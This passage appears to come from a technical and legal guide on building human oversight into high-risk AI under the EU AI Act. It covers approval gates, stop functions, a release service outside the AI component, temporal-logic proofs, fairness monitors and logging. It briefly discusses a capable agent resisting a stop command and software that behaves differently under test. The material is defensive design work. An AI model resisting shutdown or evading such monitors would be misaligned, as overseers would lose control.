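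AESIA also uses an insulin pump as an example, but in its version a doctor validates each proposed dose before the patient refills the pump. Approval works here because the dose can wait for the doctor.

When a person cannot intervene in time, people can still control the system before and after the event. A clinician can set an insulin pump's maximum hourly dose in advance, the pump can suspend delivery automatically when it predicts low blood sugar, and the clinic can later review the stored data and change the settings. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight exercised in advance is compatible with Article 14, and that providers have to design for it if reacting live is not effective enough on its own. The paper treats advance oversight as a complement to live intervention, which seems right, since Article 14 still requires that people can interrupt a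 system in use. If limits, automatic protection and later review together leave too much risk, the provider should not let the function run unattended.

### Seven designs and how they fail

Engineers can describe each design by its states and transitions. A state is a condition that the software records for a case or for the whole system, such as "awaiting approval", and a transition is a permitted move from one state to another. Engineers can then use this description to prove some properties of the software, for instance that it cannot send a letter without approval.

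| Design | States and transitions | Article 14 ability |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Proposed → approved or changed → in effect. Without a person's decision, the case stays at "proposed". | Disregard or override, point (d) |
| Delay with a right of veto | Proposed → waiting → in effect when the time runs out. A veto moves the case from "waiting" to "stopped". | Override, point (d) |
| Alert that calls a person in | Proposed → in effect. A warning sign moves the case to "held" instead, until a person releases or changes it. | Notice anomalies, point (a); override, point (d) |
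| Continuous monitoring | Running → restricted or stopped, whenever the person watching decides. | Monitor, point (a); intervene, point (e) |
| Retrospective review with reversal | In effect → under review → confirmed or reversed. | Monitor, point (a); reverse, point (d) |
| Stop to a safe state | Running → stopping → halted → running again after a check. | Interrupt, point (e) |
| Two independent reviewers | Match withheld → confirmed once → confirmed twice → released. One rejection ends the process. | Two-person rule, paragraph 5 |

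An **approval gate** takes staff time on every case. If a caseworker is slow, a wrong refusal stays on hold, but a family can be left waiting for money. The typical failure is approval without judgement, which Baum and Laux do not count as oversight. When cases back up, a manager may also ask for a rule that releases each one after 48 hours, which would turn the gate into a delay with a right of veto, although the screen would look the same. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that bottlenecks give organisations a reason to oversee less. It recommends software that traces which actions depend on a held action and continues with those that don't. In the aid office, a query about one family's payslip should not delay the letters to everyone else. This matters most for agents, which may take many actions in one task.

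A **delay with a right of veto** takes less work, because a caseworker acts only when she objects. But every family waits longer for a decision, including those whose proposals were right. The design typically fails when cases take effect unread. In the aid office, caseworkers can check only 300 of the 500 daily proposals, so 200 would pass without a careful check. A longer delay helps with a single slow case, but it does not make up for a permanent shortage of staff, so extending it from one day to five would still leave 200 proposals a day unchecked.

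One remedy is to spend more time reviewing the proposals that could do more harm. Suppose 150 of the 500 daily proposals are refusals or awards below what the family asked for. Checking each of these for 12 minutes takes 30 of the 60 hours that the eight caseworkers have in a day. That leaves 30 hours for the other 350 proposals, or about 5.1 minutes each.

With an **alert**, caseworkers check only the cases that the software flags as suspicious. Suppose a warning function flags 80 per cent of the wrong proposals and 10 per cent of the correct ones. In a month it flags 400 of the 500 wrong proposals and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Checking all 1,350 takes 270 of the office's 1,200 working hours. However, 70 per cent of the alerts are false, and after a few weeks caseworkers may dismiss them by habit. The 100 wrong proposals without an alert take effect without review. Even if caseworkers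 did open them, the missing alert could falsely reassure them. Gaube and colleagues list unwarranted reassurance from missed findings among the risks in their example of AI support for reading brain scans.

**Continuous monitoring** requires somebody's attention for as long as the system runs. Air traffic controllers work this way and compare the computer's predictions with other instruments. This design typically fails because attention fades; Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. It also fails when a dashboard isn't linked to any action. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an online guide for engineers, divides the duties in Article 14 into making a system observable, informing the overseer and making the system controllable. Almost all the engineering practices it presents relate to observation. It also links tracking a model's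 performance to point (e), because a decline can prompt retraining. That is a generous reading, as retraining may take weeks and the system can keep running in the meantime.

**Retrospective review** is easy to fit into working hours, but it happens after the decision has taken effect. If 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 500 will find 25 of the errors on average, even if she recognizes every error she sees. That may be enough to discover that the system misreads seasonal income, but about 475 families will still have a wrong decision unless she searches for similar cases.

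Having two people review each biometric match doubles the work and takes longer. The benefit depends on how independently they judge it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 per cent, but the figure stays at 20 per cent if the second always copies the first. The system should therefore choose the reviewers itself and hide the first answer from the second reviewer. Even then, the same high similarity score may sway both. The draft European standard on human oversight has separate clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on the independence of reviewers, according to the contents list published by DIN.

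The approval gate, the design AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses, does not appear in the titles of the draft's three general categories of measures. The draft could still change, since the public comment period ends on 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

### Disregard, override and reverse

*Disregarding* a proposal means deciding the case without it, so the software must let a caseworker go from the application to a decision without needing the model's output. If the form for her own decision opens only after the model has produced an amount, she cannot decide the case while the model is down.

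*Overriding* means replacing the model's output before it takes effect. The software has to carry the new value to every place that would otherwise use the old one. A common mistake would be to correct the amount on the screen but leave the payment file using the model's figure. The override should also last, so if the model recalculates all open cases overnight, it must not overwrite the caseworker's amount.

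*Reversing* an output means undoing its consequences after it has taken effect. Restoring the old database entry is only a small part of this, because it doesn't return the money the bank has already moved or change the fact that the family has read the letter. The software also needs *compensating actions*, which are new steps that counteract the effects of earlier ones.

Suppose the city refuses a family 600 euros a month on 3 March and reverses the decision on 20 April. The system has to create the monthly payment, add the missed payments and send a letter that withdraws the refusal. If it also reported the refusal to the housing office, it has to send a correction there, because the office may otherwise act on the old report. It has to record the corrected decision before it orders the payment, because the payment system may reject an order without a valid basis.

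An error in the family's favour is harder to reverse. If the system paid 900 euros a month instead of 600 for two months, the compensating action would be to reclaim 600 euros, but the family may have spent the money in good faith, and the law may limit what the city can recover. The software should stop the overpayment and leave any claim for repayment to a person, since an automatic demand could do more harm than the original error.

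The company can prepare by listing every action that has effects outside the system. For each one, it names the compensating action, the person who may start it and the last moment at which it works. An action without a usable compensating action should require approval before it runs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly recommends confirmation before high-impact actions, undo functions where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

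*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) requires that people be able to end an intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects, because overseers make mistakes too. For example, a caseworker who types 60 instead of 600 should be able to withdraw her own decision as easily as she could have rejected the system's.

### A safe state for each system

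An insulin pump's stop function cannot simply switch everything off, because one device can need different safe states for different faults. Gaube and colleagues list two acute dangers for the wearer, severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Cutting off insulin helps against low blood sugar, but a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for too long can develop ketoacidosis. If the sensor fails, a plausible safe state is a fixed background dose set by the wearer's clinician and a clear signal that the wearer now has to manage the rest. If the pump has just delivered too much insulin, it should first pause.

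In other industries too, stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous. Perez explains that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a fixed order. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, and Gaube and colleagues report that many air traffic control organisations keep basic backup systems with just enough functions for all aircraft to land safely.

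In its safe state, the aid system could stop issuing new decisions but continue monthly payments that a person has already approved, because families depend on them. It could move all undecided applications to a list for caseworkers to process by hand, with the most urgent first. The designers also have to decide what happens to half-finished actions. If the system has sent a payment order but not the matching letter, the stop procedure should either send the letter or cancel the order.

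A person should also be able to stop one part of a system without stopping the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The aid system would have the same weakness with a single switch for the whole city. With separate switches for districts, refusals and seasonal income, the office could halt the faulty part and keep paying other families on time.

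The design also includes conditions for restarting, but laws offer little guidance on them. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume. For the aid system, the company could require the stop to preserve all open proposals, their supporting documents and the model version. The head of the social office could restart the system once someone has found the cause and the repaired version has passed its tests. Technical standards may provide more detail. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) addresses control points and transitions to a safe state, and ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* extends it.

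### A control path outside the AI component

Suppose the reject button sends a message to the model, which then recalculates the amount and writes it into the payment file. If the model crashes, the button stops working when the caseworker needs it. An update to the model could also change how it handles her objection, and nobody would notice until a family received the wrong amount.

A better design puts a separate program, the release service, between the model and the outside world. The model can write proposals into a database but cannot send anything. Only the release service has access to the letter printer and the city's payment system, and it sends only decisions that an authorised person has made. If a decision is missing or unreadable, it sends nothing. The stop function blocks the release service directly, so it works whatever the model is doing. The release service contains no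 AI and follows a few fixed rules, which makes it much easier to test than the model.

Engineers of safety-critical equipment have long worked on functions of this kind under the name *functional safety*, and ISO's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI in that setting. On Perez's reading of the technical research, nobody can guarantee a stop from inside a highly capable AI agent, which might work against it, so control has to come from external layers that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. One proposal gives the stop command priority over all the agent's other objectives, but even this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state. The aid system doesn't plan ahead and has no incentive to resist a stop, but the risk of crashes and faulty updates is enough to justify keeping the stop control outside it.

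Two programs that run separately can still fail together if they depend on the same component. Gaube and colleagues note that an insulin pump's warnings can fail because of sensor errors, lost signals or an empty battery. Some of these faults also disturb the dosing. A finger-prick test is a good check because it doesn't depend on the pump or its sensor. In the aid office, the release service might use the same login server as the model, so one failure would lock caseworkers out of both. A tester can look for such shared components by switching off the model, cutting its network connection, and then trying to override a proposal and stop the system.

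### Permissions and real authority

Even a working stop function needs someone ready to use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, passengers went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. An employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

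In an office, people may also doubt whether they are allowed to intervene. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. A collection of harmful incidents probably misses many cases in which someone intervened early enough, so this figure doesn't measure how often stop functions fail. Where a stop had been possible, the reason nobody intervened varied with the type of harm. For physical harm, the technical means were mostly missing. For informational, economic and social harm, including biased risk scoring, somebody could usually have intervened in practice but nobody had clear authority. This difference is more useful here than the overall figure, because a wrong refusal of aid belongs to the group in which authority was missing.

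The software can assign each transition to a role, so that it is explicit who has authority over it. A caseworker can hold or override any of her own cases without permission. She can also freeze all outgoing refusals at once if she suspects a general fault. Only the head of the office can lift the freeze, so stopping is easier than restarting. An unnecessary freeze is a nuisance for families because it delays up to 150 letters by a day, but without a freeze, 150 families could receive a wrong refusal if the fault affects them all.

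Other permissions have to be narrow. The model's account must not be able to approve anything, and the company's technicians should be able to repair the system without being able to decide cases. None of this stops a manager from criticising a caseworker every time she freezes the letters. The city can give the caseworker written authority to freeze them, but it also has to accept the delays when she turns out to be wrong.

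### What the caseworker needs to see

The screen's design strongly affects how quickly a caseworker detects an error. The screen should place the August payslip next to the calculated yearly income and highlight the relevant line. It should also show the calculation from income to refusal, so the caseworker can see which figure would change the result.

Uncertainty is most helpful when the screen attaches it to a particular item. "Only one payslip found for twelve months" shows her where to look, while a single score for the whole proposal does not. If the company shows a percentage, it has to check that the number is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 of every 100 proposals marked 90 per cent certain are right. If only 70 are right, the number will mislead her and the company should leave it out.

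Software should show a known limitation when it applies to the case being reviewed. A manual may explain that the system handles seasonal work badly, but a caseworker who read it months ago may not remember. A simple rule can display a reminder whenever the employer is a hotel and the file contains only summer payslips. The rule should run outside the model, since a model that misreads a payslip is unlikely to flag the error.

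AESIA's guide says officials who grant aid should be told in plain language whether decisions follow the aid policy, how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. A caseworker with a few minutes for each file cannot study these statistics every time, so they belong on an overview page, mainly for the person who looks for patterns across all applications.

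The controls need as much care as the information. If approving takes five seconds and overriding takes four minutes of form-filling, a caseworker with 7.2 minutes for a file has only 3.2 minutes to read it before an override. *Intervenability* calls for controls that are as easy to reach as an emergency stop, and for everyone affected to be able to see when an intervention begins and ends. If a caseworker has taken over a file, her colleague at the counter should be able to see this, or he may tell the family that the system's proposal still stands.

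Gaube and colleagues point out that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

### The aid system from proposal to payment

Put together, these parts give the following path for an application:

1. **Received.** The system reads the documents and links each figure to the line it came from.
2. **Proposed.** The model writes a proposal into the database. Separate rules look for contradictions, such as one summer payslip for a whole year, and add a warning to the file.
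3. **Open.** A caseworker examines the file, spending 12 minutes on refusals and low awards and about 5 on other proposals. She accepts the proposal, changes it or decides without it. If nobody has decided after three working days, the file goes to a senior caseworker. It never approves itself.
4. **Decided.** The release service checks that an authorised person made the decision and that the letter and the payment order contain the same amount.
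5. **Waiting to leave.** The letter and the payment order stay in the outbox until 18:00. Until then, the caseworker can recall her decision with one click.
6. **In effect.** The letter and the payment order go out. From now on, an authorised caseworker can only reverse the decision, which starts the compensating actions.
7. **Under review.** Each week, a reviewer who decides no applications herself compares results across districts and looks for groups of similar errors. She can reopen cases and stop the system.

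The system records every transition. A full stop moves undecided files to the manual list and freezes the outbox, while monthly payments already in effect continue.

This design combines an approval gate with a short delay, warnings, retrospective review and a stop function. It gives the caseworker a real chance to catch the misread payslip, but it takes all 60 hours that the eight caseworkers work each day. If reversals and queries from families take six of those hours, and refusals and low awards still get 12 minutes each, the time for each of the other 350 proposals a day falls from 5.1 to 4.1 minutes. The city then has to hire more people or accept quicker checks of those proposals, some of which may overpay families who later have to repay the money.

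## What can be proved about the software alone?

The aid system's design has a strict rule that nothing leaves the office without an authorised person's decision. Even if the rule holds in fifty tests, it could still fail when events happen in an unusual order. Engineers have methods that examine every order of events a model of the software permits. The company can use these methods to establish that an override exists, works and cannot be skipped, but not that a caseworker uses it well.

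*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button", or researchers can study whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. A proof about the software shows far more than a ticked checklist item, because a stop button can exist and do nothing. But the proof involves no overseer, so it cannot replace the study. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and no property of the release service guarantees that impact.

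### Four properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. It treats a run of the software as a sequence of states and defines which sequences are acceptable. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models. The properties below need only a few symbols:

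| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ P | P is true in every state from now on ("always") |
| ◇ P | P is true now or in some later state ("eventually") |
| ◇≤60 P | P is true at some moment within the next 60 seconds |
| P W Q | P stays true until Q becomes true; if Q never does, P stays true forever ("weak until") |
| P → Q | if P is true, Q is true |
| ¬ P | P is not true |
| P ∧ Q | P and Q are both true |
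| ∃ r | there is an r such that |

**Approval.** The system pays only if an authorised person has approved the payment:

□ ( pay(c) → approved(c) )

Here *c* is a case, and *pay(c)* is true when the release service sends the payment order for it. *Approved(c)* becomes true when an authorised person approves the case, and false again if she withdraws her approval. A second formula of the same form covers the letter.

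A formula can easily fail to capture the intended requirement. *CaMeLoT* (2026) contains a rule called "human approval before strong action" for an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks. The agent may disconnect a computer or disable an account only after calling the function that requests approval. Taken literally, the rule allows these actions even if the human refuses or never answers.

**Stop.** After a stop, the system releases nothing new until an authorised person restarts it, and it reaches its safe state within 60 seconds:

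□ ( stop → ( (¬ start W restart) ∧ ◇≤60 safe ) )

*Start* is true when the release service begins to release a decision. A rule of "no letter and no payment after a stop" would forbid the service from sending the letter that belongs to a payment order already on its way, so the engineer has to decide what counts as new when she writes the formula. The company chose the 60-second limit. Without a limit, a safe state reached next year would satisfy the formula.

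**Override.** Once a caseworker has entered an amount, it stays in force until an authorised person changes it:

□ ( override(c, v) → ( amount(c) = v W change(c) ) )

*Override(c, v)* is true when the system has stored her amount *v* for case *c*, and *change(c)* is true when an authorised person enters a different decision. The model's nightly recalculation is not such a change, so it violates the property if it alters the amount.

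**Two reviewers.** The aid system uses no biometrics, but a system that matches faces has to satisfy the two-person rule in Article 14(5), unless an exception applies. Nobody may act on a match *m* unless two different reviewers have confirmed it:

□ ( use(m) → ∃ r₁ ∃ r₂ ( r₁ ≠ r₂ ∧ confirmed(r₁, m) ∧ confirmed(r₂, m) ) )

This formula leaves out the word "separately" in paragraph 5. Suppose the system shows a match to the second reviewer only after the first has confirmed it. Even if the screen hides the first answer, the second reviewer can work it out, because a rejected match would never have reached her. To prevent this, the system has to send each match to both reviewers regardless of what either decides. This requirement can be stated precisely, but only by comparing two runs of the system, one where the first reviewer confirms the match and one where the first reviewer rejects it.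 The second reviewer must see the same thing in both. Logicians call a property that relates several runs a *hyperproperty*.

A system that never pays anyone satisfies the approval property. The company therefore also needs a progress property, such as □ ( received(c) → ◇ decided(c) ), which requires that every application eventually gets a decision. To prove it, an engineer has to assume that an action that remains possible eventually happens. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes how the specification language TLA+ expresses such assumptions. In the aid office, the action is a caseworker's decision, so the assumption concerns staffing. The property also sets no deadline, so it can still hold while the backlog grows. With 500 applications a day and time for only 300 careful checks, the backlog would grow by 200 a day. After 60 working days, 12,000 applications would be waiting, which is 40 days of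 work.

### Four ways to check them

**Model checking** is the most thorough method. An engineer describes the software as a set of initial states and permitted steps. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of communication protocols for AI agents, explains that the model checker TLC then explores every state that a finite version of the description can reach. If a state violates a property, TLC returns a *counterexample*, a shortest sequence of steps leading to that state. The researchers replay this sequence against the running software to see whether the fault is real. They also check each property separately, because TLC otherwise stops at the first violation.

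For the aid system, a model with two applications, two caseworkers and three possible amounts might be enough to start with. The engineer can let the AI component write any amount into the database at any time, without modelling how it calculates, and check whether the release service still behaves correctly. If it does, the result holds however badly the AI performs. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) likewise recommends using formal methods to verify the deterministic controls around an AI model but not its open-ended reasoning, which they cannot verify.

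*Agentproof* (2026) is a simpler variant that checks only the workflow. It examines every path through the workflow graph and can detect a missing approval step or a branch that bypasses approval. If a manager asked for automatic release after 48 hours, it would find the branch this creates.

**Runtime monitoring** checks whether the events of the live system satisfy a property. It tests the actual software, but only on the runs that occur. Agentproof can use the same policy before deployment and during operation. An alarm after the payment is of limited use to the family, so the check should run inside the release service, where it can block the order.

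*SARC* (2026) shows such a check for purchasing. Any order above a set value waits for a designated person, and the system denies it if she doesn't decide in time. The paper describes each step from the law to the running check as mechanical once the previous step is in place, but it describes the interpretation of "effective oversight" as a documented institutional decision. A court could reject that interpretation even if the check works exactly as specified. The aid office also needs a different default, in which an application stays open until someone decides. A denied purchase order delays a company, but automatic denial would refuse aid to a family because nobody had read their file.

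**Access-control tests** check which accounts can perform which actions. Five kinds of account (caseworker, senior caseworker, head of office, company technician and the AI component) and six actions (approve, recall, freeze, lift the freeze, restart and pay) give 30 combinations to test, and the forbidden ones matter most. The tester should also send commands directly to the payment interface, because a command may still work when its button is hidden. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that withdrawing a permission has to take effect in the middle of a workflow, and that a consent screen at the start is not enough. A tester can check this by withdrawing the release service's right to pay halfway through a batch and seeing whether the next payment order is still sent.

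**Fault injection** means causing faults deliberately. The tester cuts the connection to the bank after the payment order but before the letter, fills the disk, or crashes the AI component, and then presses stop. Buscemi and colleagues list controlled fault injection under robustness but not under human oversight. An assessor who followed their list could confirm that an override exists without trying it during a failure, when people are most likely to need it.

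| Property | Most suitable method | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Model checking, because the danger lies in unusual orders of events | A check in the release service; access-control tests for other routes to the bank |
| Stop | Fault injection, because the time to a safe state depends on real components | Model checking of the ban on new releases |
| Override | Model checking with recalculations at any time | A monitor that reports every changed amount |
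| Two reviewers | Access-control tests with one, two and identical accounts | A check before anyone can use the match |

### A payment that changes after approval

The approval property has a serious gap, which a short sequence of events reveals:

1. At 10:00 the system proposes 600 euros a month for a family. The caseworker reads the file and approves, so *approved(c)* becomes true.
2. At 14:00 the AI component recalculates cases after an update and changes the amount in the database to 450 euros.
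3. At 18:00 the release service finds that an authorised person has approved the case. It compares the letter with the payment order, and both contain 450 euros because both take the amount from the database.
4. The service sends them, and the family gets 150 euros a month less than the caseworker approved.

The formula is true throughout this run, so a model checker would report no error. The override property doesn't catch the error either, because the caseworker accepted the proposal and never entered an amount of her own. The mistake is in the formula, which identifies the approved action only by its case number. If the engineer adds the requirement that the paid amount equal the approved one, the model checker will find the four steps and report them as a violation.

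EU rules for online payments require the code that a payer enters to be specific to the amount and payee she sees, so that nobody can use it for another transaction. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites these rules and applies the same requirement to approvals for AI agents. Each approval should be specific to the exact action that the system executes.

The company can do this with a fingerprint, or *hash*, a short value that a program calculates from data. If anyone changes even one digit of the data, the fingerprint almost certainly changes too. When the caseworker approves, the system calculates the fingerprint of the exact decision on her screen, including the amount, the start date, the bank account and the text of the letter, and stores it with her approval. At 18:00 the release service calculates the fingerprint again from what it is about to send. The two values differ in the example,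 so it sends nothing and returns the case to her with the change marked. The property becomes:

□ ( pay(c, d) → valid(c, h(d)) )

Here *d* is the full content of the decision and *h(d)* is its fingerprint. *Valid(c, h(d))* is true if an authorised person has approved this fingerprint for case *c* and has not withdrawn the approval, and the service has not already used that approval.

The last condition prevents double payment. If the bank receives an order but its confirmation gets lost, the release service might send the order again, and the content would still match the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) therefore makes each approval usable once and has the system claim it before the first step that has an effect. If the service crashes between claiming the approval and sending the order, the family gets nothing, so the service has to check with the bank before anyone tries again.

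The fingerprint helps only if the screen and the payment order use the same data. If the AI component writes its own summary for the caseworker, she may approve a description that doesn't match the action. The company also has to choose what the fingerprint covers. Leaving out the bank account could let the money go to the wrong person, but including the AI component's version number would mean that an update at noon cancels every approval from that morning. New evidence is harder to handle. If a letter of dismissal arrives at 15:00, the approved amount hasn't changed, but the reasons for it have. *Beyond Approved Actions* treats a changed state as grounds for invalidating an approval, and the aid office could do the same for new documents about income, though this would mean repeating some work.

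### Formal methods that inform the overseer

The properties described so far restrict what software may do with a person's decision. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) uses related methods to give the person better information. *Software doping* means hidden functions that work against the user's interest. In the diesel emissions scandal, for example, car makers installed software that ran the exhaust cleaning properly under official test conditions and switched it off elsewhere.

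Biewer and colleagues look for such behaviour without access to the program. Their criterion is that a small deviation from the official test must not cause a large change in emissions. A search algorithm starts with one speed profile and changes it at random, mostly keeping changes that bring it closer to violating this criterion. It occasionally keeps a worse profile to avoid getting stuck.

Biewer and colleagues applied the search to two Audi A6 diesel cars, using emissions estimated from recorded drives. Speeds could differ from the official test by up to 15 km/h. For the car from 2020, they estimated 86 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test and allowed a deviation of up to 88. The search found a driving profile with a predicted 182 milligrams, a violation because it is 96 above the estimate. For the successor from 2021, they estimated 9 milligrams and allowed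 a deviation of up to 40, but the search found no profile above 11, even in 100 runs. These results are predictions, since they left driving the profiles with a real car to future work.

The same search can look for unfair treatment of a person. For each applicant, the monitor invents similar applicants, runs them through the system and looks for the one whose result differs most from what the similarity would justify. The overseer sees the system's output, the invented counterpart with its output, and a score:

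*score = (allowed difference − actual difference) ÷ allowed difference*

A score between 0 and 1 means the monitor found no violation, and a negative score means it found one. In the aid office, the system proposes refusing aid to the mother who works summers in a hotel. The monitor might generate a fictional woman with the same yearly income in equal monthly payments, for whom the system proposes 600 euros. If the office allows a difference of 50 euros between two people this similar, the score is (50 − 600) ÷ 50 = −11. The caseworker learns from the score that something is wrong, and from the comparison that she should check how the system treats uneven monthly income.

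A negative score proves a violation of the chosen fairness rule, at least for a system that always gives the same output for the same input. A positive score proves little, because the search may have run out of time before it found a counterexample. Biewer and colleagues warn that overseers could mistake a positive score for proof of fairness. Somebody also has to define how similar two people are and how much their results may differ, and there is no standard way to do this. If the office treated a summer payslip as a large difference, the monitor would accept the refusal.

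Biewer and colleagues argue that the law even requires such tools where they are the only way to ensure effective oversight. That condition is hard to meet so far. They demonstrated the monitor on an invented university admission system and had yet to study it with real decision-makers.

Later work has made such monitoring more practical. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that compares each new case with real past cases instead of invented ones. When two similar cases have led to different outputs, Clemont raises an alarm and lists the earlier cases for an expert to examine. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for a neural network with more than 350 million parameters. Using real cases spares the caseworker implausible comparisons, but Biewer and colleagues had avoided relying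 on them for a good reason. An applicant's protection would depend on whether somebody similar had already applied, so the first seasonal worker in Clemont's records would have nobody to be compared with.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) monitors groups and plots the results live, which would suit the aid office's weekly reviewer better than a caseworker with one file. The researchers applied it to content decisions by the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software consistently decided more than 90 per cent of the Italian and English cases, while its share of German cases often fell below 80 per cent and approached 100 per cent at weekends. The researchers suspect a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages. A reviewer could find a similar pattern in refusals by district, but she would still have to find out whether it was unjust. One of FairMon's fairness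 measures also requires the correct outcome for each person, which the aid office rarely knows at the time.

### What a proof takes for granted

A model-checking result applies to the model, and programmers may change the software without updating the model. *TLA-Verus* warns that the guarantees may then no longer hold for the code. A model can also be incomplete from the start. If the engineer forgets to include the AI component's recalculation of cases, no counterexample will contain a recalculation to replay against the real system. The company should therefore repeat the model check whenever a change affects the release service, and keep the runtime check in place.

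TLC's results are also limited to the sizes checked. *Anumati* (2026) used TLC to check that AI agents accept each other's usage policies before they act. The check covered up to three policy updates, two changes in an agent's capabilities and four adherence events under each consent, and the paper states that this does not prove the result for larger numbers. If a fault in the aid system occurs only with three or more caseworkers, checking a model with two will not find it.

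Every proof also relies on components that the engineer has not examined. The approval property assumes that the release service is the only route to the bank. If an accountant can enter payments by hand, the city can still pay an amount that no caseworker approved, even though the proof is correct.

Clocks cause subtler problems. Suppose a caseworker recalls a decision when her computer shows 17:59:50, but the release service's clock is 30 seconds ahead and it has already sent the letter. The company can avoid disputes over whether a recall was in time by using only the service's clock and showing its time next to the recall button. The 60-second limit for stopping needs a clock on a separate machine, because a frozen server may stop tracking time.

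The weakest assumption in the two-reviewer property is that different people use the two accounts. Article 14 requires two natural persons, but the formula compares only accounts. An official who knows a colleague's password can confirm the same match twice, and the software will register two reviewers. Requiring a personal security key at each confirmation makes this harder, but the colleague can lend the key too.

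## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

If an official confirms a biometric match twice, using a borrowed password the second time, the log correctly records confirmations from two accounts, but only one person confirmed the match. The log may still be the best evidence left a year later, when the company has updated the model several times and nobody in the office remembers the case.

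### What the Act requires

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they are able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs. They should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They should support post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs after the sale. They should also help the deployer monitor the system in operation.

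None of the three purposes mentions the overseer's decisions. Arguably, the city cannot monitor the aid system properly without knowing which proposals its caseworkers corrected, but Article 12 contains no general list of fields to log. The appliedAI Institute concludes that the provider must work out the necessary data from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. A log of inputs, outputs and error messages might therefore satisfy a narrow reading of Article 12 and still be almost useless as evidence of compliance with Article 14.

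Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. If the aid system runs on the company's servers, the company may control the model's log while the city controls the caseworkers' notes, so the contract should specify who keeps which records.

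At 10,000 applications a month, a city that keeps records for the minimum six months would hold 60,000 of them. If a family discovered after eight months that the system had misread a payslip, that city would already have deleted the evidence. AESIA (2025) adds, in a separate guide to record-keeping, that nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of these provisions. However, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where certain AI systems in regulated products may depart from Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. They may do so only where other EU product law protects people at least as well. This could reduce a manufacturer's logging duties, but not a deployer's, because those are in Article 26, which is not on the list.

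Article 12(3) requires remote biometric identification systems to be able to log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who took part in verifying the result. This is the only place where Article 12 requires the identity of an overseer. The list omits what each person decided and when, so a log that meets only the minimum would show that two people took part but not that they judged separately. It also omits the input data of searches without a match, which an investigator would need to find people the system had missed. AESIA's example, a face-recognition system for work attendance, also logs the result, its confidence level and any errors.

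### Two draft standards on logging

prEN 18229-1 is Part 1 of the European series whose Part 3 covers human oversight. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, submitted it for comment in May 2026. Its clause titles cover the choice of events to log, the continual reassessment of that choice, storage, retention, log protection and privacy. The draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and has one clause for each item of the biometric minimum, the last of them titled "Natural persons involved in review". No title refers to overseers' decisions in other systems, although these could fall under the events that help a deployer monitor operation.

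ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970 on AI system logging, describes the log itself in more detail. An entry can contain a time stamp, a source, a code for the type of event (such as a user override), the data and a severity level. The draft sorts the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and it makes risk the main criterion for choosing events. Two providers can therefore log different events, but each has to justify its criteria in the technical documentation.

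Providers also have to specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. If the aid office's log server crashed at 17:00, the release service could send the day's letters without a record or hold them. Holding them is safer for refusals. For urgent payments, the office might prefer a paper record that a caseworker enters later. The draft would allow this because people can create log entries by hand.

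### One decision, field by field

In January 2028 the aid system proposes to refuse the mother who works summers in a hotel. It has multiplied her August pay of 2,400 euros by twelve. The caseworker notices the error and grants aid. An oversight record of her decision could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Number 4471, first decision | Which entries belong together? |
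| Model version | 3.2, with the settings of 10 January | Which other families got proposals from the same version? |
| Input | Fingerprints of the application and the August payslip | Which documents did the system use? |
| Proposal | Refuse; yearly income 28,800 euros | What did the system propose, and on what basis? |
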